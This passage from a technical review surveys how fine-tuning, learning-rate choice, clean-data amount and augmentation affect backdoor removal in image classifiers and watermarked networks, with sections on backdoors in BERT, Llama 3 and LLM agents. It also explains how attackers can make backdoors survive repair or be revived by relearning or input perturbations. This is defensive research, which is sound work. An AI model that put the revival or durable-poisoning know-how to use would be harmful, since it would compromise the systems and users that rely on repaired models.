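The backdoors that fine-tuning removes easily are nearly gone with only 500 clean images, while Blended is still mostly intact with 5,000. Input-Aware falls sharply between 5% and 10%. The amount of clean data doesn't explain the Trojan results, since the backdoor survives with 1% and 10% but weakens with 5%. The most likely explanation is that repeated runs of the same repair can end very differently. Without Trojan, the means are 42.6% at 1%, 39.2% at 5% and 25.9% at 10%, so most of the improvement comes between 5% and 10%.

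Fine-tuning was much more effective with 20% clean data, the most that Li and colleagues tested, but its mean ASR was still about 10 percentage points higher than that of distillation and mode connectivity repair, which both almost eliminated the backdoors. With only 1% clean data, distillation left an ASR of 35.9%, nearly as high as fine-tuning left with 5%.

Xu and colleagues tested the widest range of clean-data amounts. They trained ten networks with BadNets in their own setup and fine-tuned each for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.02. Fine-tuning removed none of the ten backdoors with 1% clean data, one at each of 2%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, six with 20%, and all ten with a clean copy of the full training set.

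These experiments change both the size of the clean set and the number of training steps, because at a fixed number of epochs, a clean set four times as large means four times as many steps. When Xu and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on networks with no backdoor, the loss of clean accuracy grew from 0.3 points with a 1% clean set to 1.1 points at 10%, then disappeared at 100%. They reasoned that extra data at first mainly adds training steps, and only later makes the clean set resemble the original data. The same could be true of backdoor removal. A defender with 500 images might do better by training for longer, but none of these comparisons tests that with the number of steps held constant.

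### The same repair on differently trained networks

BackdoorBench gives researchers common settings, which should make results comparable. Xu and colleagues checked this by running its fine-tuning baseline both in the benchmark and in their own code. Both versions used a learning rate of 0.01, 100 epochs of fine-tuning, a 5% clean set, and a BadNets attack with a 3×3 patch. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from 11 of 11 networks in BackdoorBench, leaving a mean attack success rate of 1.5%, but from only 1 of 8 in their own code, leaving a mean of 36.9%.

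The main difference was in how they had trained the networks before the repair. BackdoorBench trains a backdoored network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas they had used 40 epochs at 0.1. They therefore trained new backdoored networks in their own code, three for each of two recipes, and repaired them as before.

| Training of the backdoored network | ASR after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
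| 40 epochs at 0.1 (their original setup) | 36.9 |
| 40 epochs at 0.01 | 13.2 |
| 100 epochs at 0.01 (as in BackdoorBench) | 2.0 |

Copying the full BackdoorBench recipe made fine-tuning work, but when only its learning rate was copied, fine-tuning repaired just one of three networks. Xu and colleagues concluded that the learning rate alone was not the cause and declined to name a cause. The full recipe also planted a slightly weaker backdoor, with an ASR of 90% before repair instead of 94–95%, and three networks per recipe are too few to separate the effect of the weaker backdoor from that of training length. BackdoorBench also used PreAct-ResNet18 and a 10% poisoning rate, while the other setup used the closely related ResNet-18 and a 5% rate.

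A second experiment supports the same conclusion. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually towards the end of training. When Xu and colleagues kept it constant while training the BadNets networks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation succeeded in only 15 of 33 attempts, down from 33 of 33, although the defender's procedure was the same.

This weakens any general statement about fine-tuning and "BadNets", because the name specifies a trigger and a labelling rule but not how the attacker trains. The defender may never learn how the attacker trained the network. A backdoor could survive fine-tuning even if the attacker didn't design it to.

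The distillation baseline, in which the original network learns to match a fine-tuned copy of itself (the teacher), had a similar weakness. With BackdoorBench's settings, it failed on all eight of Xu and colleagues' own networks and left a mean ASR of 48%, compared with 1.4% in the benchmark itself. Xu and colleagues also tried a shorter, ten-epoch version. Their first teacher, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, still contained the backdoor. They replaced it with one fine-tuned at 0.05, a rate at which fine-tuning alone had removed the backdoor from all 14 networks in a larger set. Distillation then succeeded on 13 of the 14.

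A comparison between distillation and fine-tuning depends on how well the researchers set up the fine-tuning inside the distillation method. If they tune the teacher carefully but leave the standalone baseline at a default learning rate, part of distillation's apparent advantage comes from better fine-tuning.

### What the repair costs in accuracy

Comparisons normally report how much clean accuracy a defence costs alongside how far it lowers the ASR. Zhu and colleagues combined the two in a defence effectiveness rating, or DER, which BackdoorBench adopted:

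$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1\right]$$

Here $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. For Blended, fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 15.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 point, which gives a score of $(0.155 - 0.010 + 1)/2 = 0.573$. This is only a small improvement, since a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If clean accuracy rises during the repair, the $\max$ term for $\Delta\text{ACC}$ counts the loss as zero.

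Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much of the accuracy cost has anything to do with a backdoor. For every backdoored network they trained a never-poisoned twin, with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed but without the poisoned data. They then applied the same defence to both. They call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts on the scales. With $Q$ for clean accuracy and $D$ for the defence,

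$$\text{reported cost} = Q(\text{backdoored}) - Q(D(\text{backdoored})), \qquad \text{tare} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(D(\text{twin})).$$

(BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so its twins contained up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if its ASR stayed below 5%.)

For BadNets, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored networks from about 91.6% to 90.6%, a reported drop of 1.01 points. It lowered the accuracy of their twins from 93.7% to 93.6%, a drop of 0.13 points. With even the ten poisoned images removed, the twins' drop was 0.07 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Of the eight defences tested on BadNets, fine-tuning reduced the twins' accuracy the least. Distillation reduced it by 0.33 points, fine-pruning by 1.05, and I-BAU, which trains the network against perturbations designed to fool it, by 5.70.

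Xu and colleagues advise against attributing the remaining 0.88-point loss to removing the backdoor, because the backdoored networks start about two points below their twins and a low starting accuracy can itself change how much accuracy a repair loses. To check, they lowered the accuracy of some clean networks with wrong labels and of others with less training data. The repair affected the two groups differently, although neither had a backdoor to remove.

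The very small accuracy loss in clean networks also depends on fine-tuning at a low learning rate. In Xu and colleagues' setup, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 usually failed to remove the backdoor. A rate of 0.05 removed it from all eight networks, but lowered the accuracy of matching networks without backdoors by 4.4 points.

In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning often seems to improve networks backdoored with WaNet, Input-Aware or BPP, an attack that reduces an image's range of colours. Xu and colleagues traced this to the learning-rate schedules in the configuration files. Most networks in the benchmark train for 100 epochs while the learning rate falls smoothly, and the final decrease helps them settle at a higher accuracy. For these three attacks, the files first lower the rate at epoch 100, when training ends, so it stays at 0.01 throughout. The original code for the attacks lowered the rate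 at the same epochs but ran for 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

Fine-tuning then gives these networks some of the training they missed, and their accuracy rises. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the scheduler setting between WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the accuracy of the never-poisoned twins before repair and the average accuracy they lost under fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation, where a negative loss means accuracy rose.

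| Attack files | Learning rate in training | Twin's accuracy (%) | Mean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | constant (original) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | falling (swapped) | 94.18 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | falling (original) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | constant (swapped) | 91.09 | −2.08 |

In 131 of 132 individual comparisons, the scheduler predicted whether the difference was positive or negative, whichever attack the files came from. The networks in the table have no working backdoor, so the gain cannot come from removing one.

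At least two newer defences have presented such gains in clean accuracy as a merit. TSBD (2024) reported higher average clean accuracy than the unrepaired networks, and CGD (2025) reported an improvement of 3.4 points for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran the released code on matching networks that had never been poisoned, the two methods raised accuracy by 1.1 and 2.4 points. When the original training used a falling learning rate, both methods lowered accuracy instead. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, these two relied decisively on the affected results to claim that repair does not reduce clean accuracy. The flaw does not change how defences rank against a single attack, since they all start from the same network, but it does distort averages over several attacks.

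A low starting point also explains why mean clean accuracy rose in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Fine-tuning brought the networks with SIG and the clean-label attack from about 84.5% back to a little over 90%. WaNet gained 0.3 points, and the other seven settings lost 0.4 to 1.5 points. The gain is real for a user who has received a damaged network, but it comes from extra training on clean images and would occur without a backdoor.

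### Whether a low ASR means the backdoor is gone

A repaired network might no longer respond to its trigger but still keep most of what it learned about the trigger. Researchers can check for this by training the repaired network and one that never had the backdoor on the same poisoned data. If the repair removed everything, both should learn the backdoor equally slowly.

Sha and colleagues ran this test on a model they had repaired by fine-tuning. The repaired model relearned the backdoor in two epochs, while a clean model needed seven. Fine-tuning had therefore made the trigger ineffective, but the network still differed from one that had never seen it.

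Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found the same weakness in five more elaborate defences, including FT-SAM. All five had reduced the ASR to a low level, but the backdoors returned after five epochs of further training on a small set that included a few triggered images. The ASR rose by about 82 points on average for a pruning method called ANP and by about 85 points for FST, a variant of fine-tuning. Clean networks given the same training kept a low ASR, so the small set was not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch.

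In an ideal repair, the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, this left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 1.3%, which rose only to 2.2% after further training. A real defender cannot do this, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible without training a new network. Two networks with almost the same ASR after repair can therefore differ greatly in how easily the backdoor comes back.

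To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

The mixture is the repaired network at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. In an equal mixture, the ASR was already above 20% for the ordinary defences but 2% or less for the ideal repair. After the ideal repair, the backdoor reappeared only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues concluded that ordinary defences stop too early, at the first weights they reach where the trigger no longer works, and that a little training in the wrong direction is enough to undo the repair.

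They used this to design a defence that pushes the weights further from the backdoored network, using reconstructed triggers instead of the real one. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the mean attack success rate was 2.2% after the defence and 4.6% after the further training. A larger push made the repair more durable but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

Relearning requires access to the weights or to later training data, which an attacker may not have. Min and colleagues therefore also looked for input changes that would revive the backdoor without altering the repaired network. Small changes computed separately for each triggered image raised the ASR by 66 points on average. When they computed changes for one defence and applied them to networks repaired by the others, the mean ASR was 32%. The same changes had little effect on clean networks, which again suggests that the repaired networks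 had kept part of the backdoor.

The five defences did not include standard fine-tuning, so the result of Sha and colleagues is more direct evidence about it. There is little reason to expect standard fine-tuning to do better on the relearning test, since FT-SAM, a stronger version of it, failed. The risk is greatest when users keep training a network on data they have not checked. A few triggered images in that data could restore the backdoor, even if the network had passed every earlier test.

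## Experiments that vary the learning rate

The usual advice in transfer learning is to use a small learning rate, but the fine-tuning baselines in the benchmark comparisons use initial rates from 0.01 to 0.1. Xu and colleagues removed their backdoors at 0.05 and usually failed at 0.01. Other groups have also varied the rate, and in most of their experiments a small rate preserves both the backdoor and clean accuracy, while a large rate damages both. The defender therefore needs a rate, or a sequence of rates, that removes the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy too much.

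### A trojan that survives at the most accurate rate

In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) hid a trojan in the convolutional layers of VGG16, an ImageNet network that engineers often reuse to extract features. The attack has no fixed target label. A second network turns any picture, such as one of a guinea pig, into a small trigger pattern, and the trojaned network classifies an image with that pattern as a guinea pig.

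The researchers adapted the trojaned network to photographs of five kinds of flower, as a victim would. With the convolutional layers frozen, accuracy was 91.6% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 38.2%. A network without the trojan gave the target label for 3.1% of triggered images. They then trained the convolutional layers too, at several learning rates. The smaller rates raised accuracy but left an ASR of 20% to 40%, so some of these runs barely weakened the trojan. The larger rates eliminated the trojan but lowered accuracy.

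Accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 0.001, which left an ASR of 17% to 29%. Ji and colleagues noted that a victim would probably choose this rate, because people reuse trained networks for their accuracy and the victim cannot see the ASR. The experiment covers only one network, one small dataset and a fairly weak attack, but later work found the same conflict between accuracy and backdoor removal with much stronger backdoors.

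### Three ways of using a backdoored network

Sha and colleagues tested fine-tuning in three settings. In the first, the user adds a new classifier to an encoder, a network that only computes features. In the second, the user takes a complete classifier, replaces its last layer and trains it for a new task. In the third, which they call standalone, the user wants the classifier for its original task and fine-tunes it only to remove a possible backdoor.

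They gave an example from each setting, with all the layers trained at the rate of the original training.

| Setting | Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BadEncoder | 99.8 | 12.7 | 1 |
| Transfer to a new task | BadNets | 94.5 | 22.1 | 100 |
| Standalone | Blended | 99.8 | 97.8 | 100 |

In the transfer example, the network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacker's target class no longer existed, so Sha and colleagues checked whether the network still put triggered images in one class. With ten classes, about 10% would end up there by chance. The ASR fell to 37.8% in the first epoch and levelled off near 20% after 20 epochs, so training for longer at the same rate did not fully remove the backdoor.

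The examples use different attacks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the setting. The standalone case is still probably the hardest, because it is the only one where the network keeps a last layer that already fits the clean images, so the gradients are small from the start. Most benchmark comparisons study this setting.

### From 0.0001 to 0.1

Sha and colleagues next varied the learning rate in the standalone setting. They found that backdoors survived 100 epochs at the original training rate, gradually faded over 100 epochs at 0.001, and disappeared within one epoch at 0.1. Clean accuracy was lower at the higher rates. They give the original rate as 0.001 when describing their set-up, but their discussion of this experiment implies 0.0001. The lower figure fits the results better, since the backdoors that survived at the original rate faded at 0.001.

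One epoch at 0.1 and 100 epochs at 0.001 have the same sum of learning rates, so they have similar limits on how far the weights can move. The result could mean that the total distance matters more than the size of each step. The single epoch at 0.1 takes a hundredth of the computing time.

To keep accuracy high as well, Sha and colleagues designed a schedule called super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back to 0.0003. This cycle repeats for about ten epochs, and for the remaining epochs the peak is only 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low ones to restore its accuracy on clean images.

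In the standalone setting, the schedule cut the ASR of Blended from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. In the transfer setting, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 9.6% within three epochs, using about a seventh of the computing time of 100 ordinary epochs. For Input-Aware in the same setting, the schedule gave a clean accuracy of 93.7% after 100 epochs, compared with 89.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

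These experiments compare a schedule that peaks at 0.1 with a constant rate at least 100 times lower. They do not include a schedule that starts at 0.1 and only decays, like the one Li and colleagues used, so the advantage may come from the high rate rather than the alternation.

### What changes with less clean data

The main caveat is the amount of clean data. In the standalone setting, Sha and colleagues normally fine-tuned on a clean copy of the whole training set, which is 20 times the size of the usual clean set. A defender with that much data could train a new network, so fine-tuning the old one would only save time.

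With 20% of the data, super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR was still 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the schedule work again against almost all the attacks. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ASR of Blended fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also lowered clean accuracy for the Blended network on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

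Part of the failure at 10% may be due to the shorter training. If the learning rate averages half its peak over the first ten epochs and each batch has 256 images, the rates summed over all steps in those epochs come to about 98 with the full dataset but only 10 with a tenth of it. The smaller total is close to those of the two benchmark baselines. The baseline that used the same Blended trigger picture, with 5% clean data, also left most of the backdoor in place. Sha and colleagues did not try more epochs on the smaller set, so they did not establish whether the defender needs a higher rate or only more steps.

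They did not report results for 5% either, but two other papers suggest that high rates reduce accuracy more when there is little clean data. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares four rates for the fine-tuning stage of its defence, with 5% clean data from CIFAR-10. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against Blended and LF. A rate of 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and 0.01 was the best compromise. The defence does more than fine-tune, so the best rate for standard fine-tuning could differ.

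*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) finds that standard fine-tuning fails when the attacker has poisoned 5% or less of the training data. Larger learning rates helped slightly against the Blended attack but reduced clean accuracy too much to be acceptable. Sha and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% throughout, so their success with high learning rates may not hold against attackers who poison less of the data.

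Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to overfitting. Their method keeps the weights fixed and trains one multiplier per neuron, which limits how much the network can change. They found that overfitting was serious with one image per class but much less so with 1% of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10).

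### Evidence from watermarks

Some companies protect their networks with watermarks that work like backdoors. The owner trains the network to give chosen wrong labels to a set of special images. If a suspect copy gives the same labels, the owner can claim it was stolen. A thief who wants to remove the watermark has much the same problem as a defender with a backdoored network, because both have the weights and some clean data but don't know the trigger.

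Adi, Baum and colleagues reported that their watermarks survived fine-tuning. In *REFIT* (2021, first released in 2019), Chen, Ding and colleagues suspected that this was because the fine-tuning learning rate, 0.001, was 100 times lower than the initial rate in the original training. They fine-tuned a watermarked network with a rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. Almost nothing changed until the rate passed 0.001. The effect became noticeable at around 0.005, and removing the watermark required an even higher rate.

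After each doubling at these higher rates, clean accuracy dropped and then recovered over the next 20 epochs, while accuracy on the watermark images kept falling. The clean images teach the network its ordinary task again but contain nothing that restores the watermark, so a high learning rate can do lasting damage to a watermark but mostly temporary damage to clean accuracy.

Chen and colleagues started with a learning rate of about 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.9 every 500 steps. They tested four kinds of watermark, including pictures unrelated to the task and images stamped with a visible word. Fine-tuning with this schedule removed all four: the network gave the owner's labels no more often than networks without a watermark might. For the stamped word on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.1% with 20% of the training data and rose to 93.5% with 80%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from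 73.8% to 68.9% with 20% of the data.

To reduce that loss, they added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value of a weight before fine-tuning, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the weight affects the network's predictions on clean images. The penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean images near their old values and leaves the others free to change. The penalty raised accuracy in the CIFAR-100 example to 71.8%. Adding unlabelled pictures from other datasets, labelled by the watermarked network, worked about equally well.

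Fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning gave similar accuracy after watermark removal when both used the same learning-rate schedule. Chen and colleagues concluded that pruning is unnecessary if the schedule is right. As with distillation, a low default learning rate for the fine-tuning baseline could make fine-pruning look better than it is.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) objected in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* that the method depends too heavily on the learning rate. They ran it at three rates and compared it with their own method, which blanks out parts of the training images and keeps the features of the altered images close to those of the originals. For CIFAR-10 with 20% of the data, the table gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of watermark images that still received the owner's label.

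| Watermark | REFIT at 0.001 | REFIT at 0.003 | REFIT at 0.005 | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 90.6 / 96.4 | 89.1 / 37.3 | 87.0 / 3.8 | 89.4 / 6.6 |
| Noise | 90.4 / 82.7 | 89.2 / 8.9 | 87.8 / 1.9 | 90.1 / 0.8 |
| Unrelated images | 89.9 / 100 | 88.7 / 35.0 | 87.5 / 22.0 | 89.1 / 14.0 |

Within this narrow range, fine-tuning goes from barely affecting the patch backdoor to almost removing it, while accuracy falls by 3.6 points. The rates are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales the step for each weight, as Adam does. Liu and colleagues also did not test the schedule that Chen and colleagues recommended, so their results support the claim that the rate matters a great deal but do not show that the schedule fails. Liu and colleagues' own method needs tuning too, since the strength of its feature penalty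 is 0.1 for handwritten digits and 2 for CIFAR-10.

### Federated learning and language models

The learning rate also affects how durable an attack appears to be. In federated learning, many participants train a shared network on their own data, and a central server combines their updates. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor, and once that participant leaves, the honest participants in effect fine-tune the network on clean data.

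Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds of such training before its ASR falls to 50%. When they raised the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the lifespan fell by 87% for one attack and by 97% to 100% for three others. A rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and much better resistance to backdoors. Raising the rate also made the backdoors harder to plant, so faster forgetting doesn't explain all of the drop in lifespan. But for the attack whose lifespan fell by 87%, the highest ASR during the attack dropped by only about four points, so forgetting probably explains most of the shorter lifespan.

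In the original code for the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate drops to 0.002 just as the attack begins. Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant rate of 0.02, which cut the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79% and clean accuracy by up to 9.7%. Attack papers can therefore make a backdoor look more durable than it is by giving the honest participants a low learning rate.

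Language models show a similar pattern at much lower learning rates. Users normally fine-tune BERT at 0.00002 to 0.00005. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), two older kinds of backdoor worked well at 0.00002, began to weaken at 0.00005 and succeeded less than half of the time at 0.00007. The paper's own attack survived until the rate was so high that the model could no longer learn its new task. An attacker can therefore raise the learning rate needed to remove a backdoor, possibly beyond what the network can tolerate.

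### Choosing a rate without seeing the trigger

Researchers can try several rates and keep the one that gives the lowest ASR, but a defender has only clean accuracy to choose by. Choosing the rate with the highest clean accuracy favours the small rates that leave the backdoor in place. Copying a published rate is also risky, because the best initial rate ranged from 0.003 to 0.15 across the datasets and watermarks that Chen and colleagues tested, although they found that 0.05 worked fairly well on all of them.

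They suggest watching how clean accuracy changes during the repair. The initial learning rate should be high enough that accuracy drops clearly in the first few steps, which indicates that the weights have moved substantially, but low enough that accuracy recovers by the end. Otherwise, the result will be little better than a network trained from scratch on the clean set.

A defender can turn this into a simple rule by deciding beforehand how much accuracy to give up. If $A_0$ is the clean accuracy before repair, $A(\eta)$ the accuracy after repair with initial rate $\eta$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable loss, the rule is to use

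$$\eta^{*} = \max\,\{\eta : A_0 - A(\eta) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The defender should measure accuracy on clean images not used for fine-tuning. The rule depends on higher learning rates removing backdoors more reliably, as they did in most of the experiments above. Following the rule does not confirm that a particular backdoor is gone, since a drop in clean accuracy shows only that weights used for clean images have changed. It also lowers accuracy in networks that never had a backdoor.

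The defender could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network, measure its ASR after fine-tuning at different learning rates, and use the results as a stand-in for the unknown backdoor's ASR. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) gives this idea some support. It reports that removing one known backdoor from a Llama 3 language model also weakened the others, and that this effect grew steadily with the learning rate. However, it removed the known backdoor by training on its trigger with harmless responses, not by fine-tuning on clean data alone.

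In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In models with two to four backdoors, they removed one directly and checked the rest. The ASR of the other backdoor fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, so a defender who saw the known backdoor disappear would usually be right to conclude that the unknown one had too. They used a single learning rate and did not test the method as a way of choosing a learning rate.

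For image classifiers, the choice of stand-in backdoor would matter a great deal. At the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, fine-tuning removed BadNets but left most of the Blended backdoor intact. A defender who tested only a corner-patch backdoor such as BadNets would have settled on a rate that fails against Blended, so the test should include at least one backdoor known to resist fine-tuning.

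## Experiments on random crop, flipping and Cutout

The standard recipe specifies a learning rate and three augmentations of the training images, namely random crop, horizontal flip and Cutout. Augmentation during the initial training on poisoned data alters the triggered images and may stop the network from associating the trigger with the target label. When a defender later fine-tunes the network on clean data, no image contains the trigger, so augmentation can affect the backdoor only indirectly.

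If $A$ stands for a random alteration, the original training includes the loss on the left for every triggered image $\tilde{x}$, while the repair includes only losses like the one on the right:

$$L(f(A(\tilde{x})),\, \text{bird}) \qquad\qquad L(f(A(x)),\, y)$$

An alteration that prevents a backdoor from forming may therefore do nothing to remove one that already exists.

### Altering triggered images during the original training

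Crop and flip do little to protect a network from a small patch. If the 3×3 patch of the running example sits in the bottom right corner, it stays whole in 25 of the 81 possible crops (31%) and disappears completely in 32 (40%). With 5,000 poisoned images, every epoch still includes about 1,500 whole patches. The flip moves half of the patches to the left corner, but their label is still "bird", so the network can learn both positions. Cutout with a 9-pixel square covers the whole patch in only 2.4% of images.

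An attacker can also choose a trigger that survives augmentation. Karim and colleagues put the patch in all four corners when they reproduced the clean-label attack, so every possible crop leaves at least one patch whole.

Stronger augmentations, which combine two training images, can make it harder for a backdoor to form. Mixup blends one image into another, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. Both mix the labels in proportion. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested both on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They put a 4×4 patch on every training image of one class, the target class, left the labels unchanged and trained a network from scratch. Without Mixup or CutMix, the network assigned all the patched images from another class to the target class. CutMix reduced this rate to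 36%, but Mixup did not reduce it.

These figures were averages over four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, used 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

| Augmentation | ASR, whole class patched (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, 10% of class patched (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.3 | 85.0 | 45.6 | 94.3 |
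| Mixup | 99.8 | 85.3 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| CutMix | 14.1 | 94.2 | 7.0 | 95.1 |

Mixup and CutMix differ in what they do to the patch. Mixup scales a patched bird image and its "bird" label by the same weight $\lambda$, so the strength of the patch still predicts the label. CutMix often covers the patch or cuts it apart, so the network also has to recognise birds without one. This explains why CutMix raised clean accuracy by nine points when the attacker had patched the whole class. When the attacker had patched only 10% of the class, most birds already had no patch, and Mixup roughly halved the ASR.

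Borgnia and colleagues also tested a related attack, and their results give some indication of how much ordinary augmentation helps. This attack uses no trigger and instead makes the network misclassify one chosen image. It succeeded 90% of the time against networks trained with crop and flip, and Cutout reduced this to 60%. When the attacker prepared the poisoned data on a network that also used Cutout, the success rate rose to 81%.

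*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) reports that using both augmentation and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values) in pretraining reduced the success rate of a clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1%, and that of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 11%. The effect of augmentation alone is unknown. *Active Poisoning* (2024) found that augmentation during training generally gave no significant protection against backdoors in classifiers of brain signals.

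These experiments are mainly useful to someone who trains a network on data from an untrusted source, because a defender who receives a trained network cannot change how it learned the trigger.

### Cutout and Mixup in clean fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested augmentation during the repair by fine-tuning the networks from their main comparison on 5% clean data, once with Cutout and once with Mixup. The table compares the ASR remaining after each with the ASR after their standard recipe.

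| Attack | Crop, flip and 9-pixel Cutout (%) | 3-pixel Cutout test (%) | Mixup test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2 | 28.2 | 68.2 |
| Trojan | 71.8 | 50.2 | 96.2 |
| Blended | 36.6 | 15.3 | 99.1 |
| Clean-label | 75.1 | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 100.0 | 52.1 |
| Refool | 14.4 | 91.9 | 8.8 |
| **Mean ASR** | **37.4** | **59.8** | **69.7** |
| **Mean clean accuracy** | **80.6** | **81.5** | **77.9** |

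They concluded that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger. Some results fit this explanation. Refool's faint reflection looks much like the second picture in a Mixup image, and Mixup reduced Refool's ASR to 8.8%. The Cutout square in this test was the same size as the BadNets and Trojan patches, and Cutout weakened both attacks.

The results for Blended do not fit the idea that an augmentation removes a backdoor better when it resembles the trigger. Blended's trigger is faint noise over the whole image, which is closer to Mixup than to Cutout's small black square, but Cutout removed most of the backdoor while Mixup left it almost intact.

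The test also does not show what crop and flip contribute. Li and colleagues kept their other settings the same, but it is unclear whether those settings included crop and flip. If they did, the smaller Cutout square was the main change from the standard recipe, and the ASR of SIG rose from 9% to 100% with it. If they did not, crop and flip might be removing SIG and Refool in the standard recipe. Li and colleagues give no separate results for crop or flip and only one figure for each attack, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

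They did suggest how the crop might weaken BadNets. The crop first adds a black border, so many of the cropped images have black strips along their edges. These strips may look enough like the patch to activate the backdoor slightly. Since the images have their true labels, fine-tuning on them would then teach the network to ignore the patch.

This is plausible because the BadNets patch occupied the bottom right corner, and the border blacks out that whole 3×3 area in 40% of crops. A 9-pixel Cutout square does so in 2.4% of images, about a sixteenth as often. The border also never reaches the centre of the image, where a full-brightness patch mostly still worked after fine-tuning.

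Two details count against the idea. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor when the central patch was slightly dimmer, which the border cannot explain. Li and colleagues also give the pixel values of the BadNets patch as 128 and 255, which are grey and white, so the patch had no black pixels that the border could resemble. Fine-tuning with and without the crop, or with a border of another colour, would test the idea.

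### Repairs designed around augmentation

Other researchers have chosen augmentation specifically to remove backdoors. Three of these methods, WILD, DeepSweep and Neural Mask Fine-Tuning, combine it with something else, so the contribution of augmentation alone is hard to measure.

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning at different learning rates with WILD, a watermark-removal method. They reasoned that watermark triggers differ in shape and position but generally cover part of the image. For WILD, they therefore made ten copies of each clean image, replaced a random rectangle in each copy with noise, and trained the network to classify the copies correctly.

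They found that this was not enough to remove the watermarks, although they give no figures for augmentation alone. Their full method adds a second term to the loss:

$$L(f(A(x)),\, y) + \beta\, D\big(g(x),\, g(A(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of features after the last convolutional layer, $D$ measures the difference between two such lists, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term trains the network to predict the right label for a partly hidden image. The second trains it to produce nearly the same features as for the original image, which should weaken any internal path that lets a small region override everything else.

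Even with this penalty, the method could fail when clean data were scarce. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and cross-entropy as the measure $D$, the network still gave the owner's label to 97% of images with the patch watermark, but to only 1% with the noise watermark. The rectangles contained random noise, which may have made the noise watermark easier to remove. Training a second network to compare the features reduced the patch watermark's rate to 3%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.2%.

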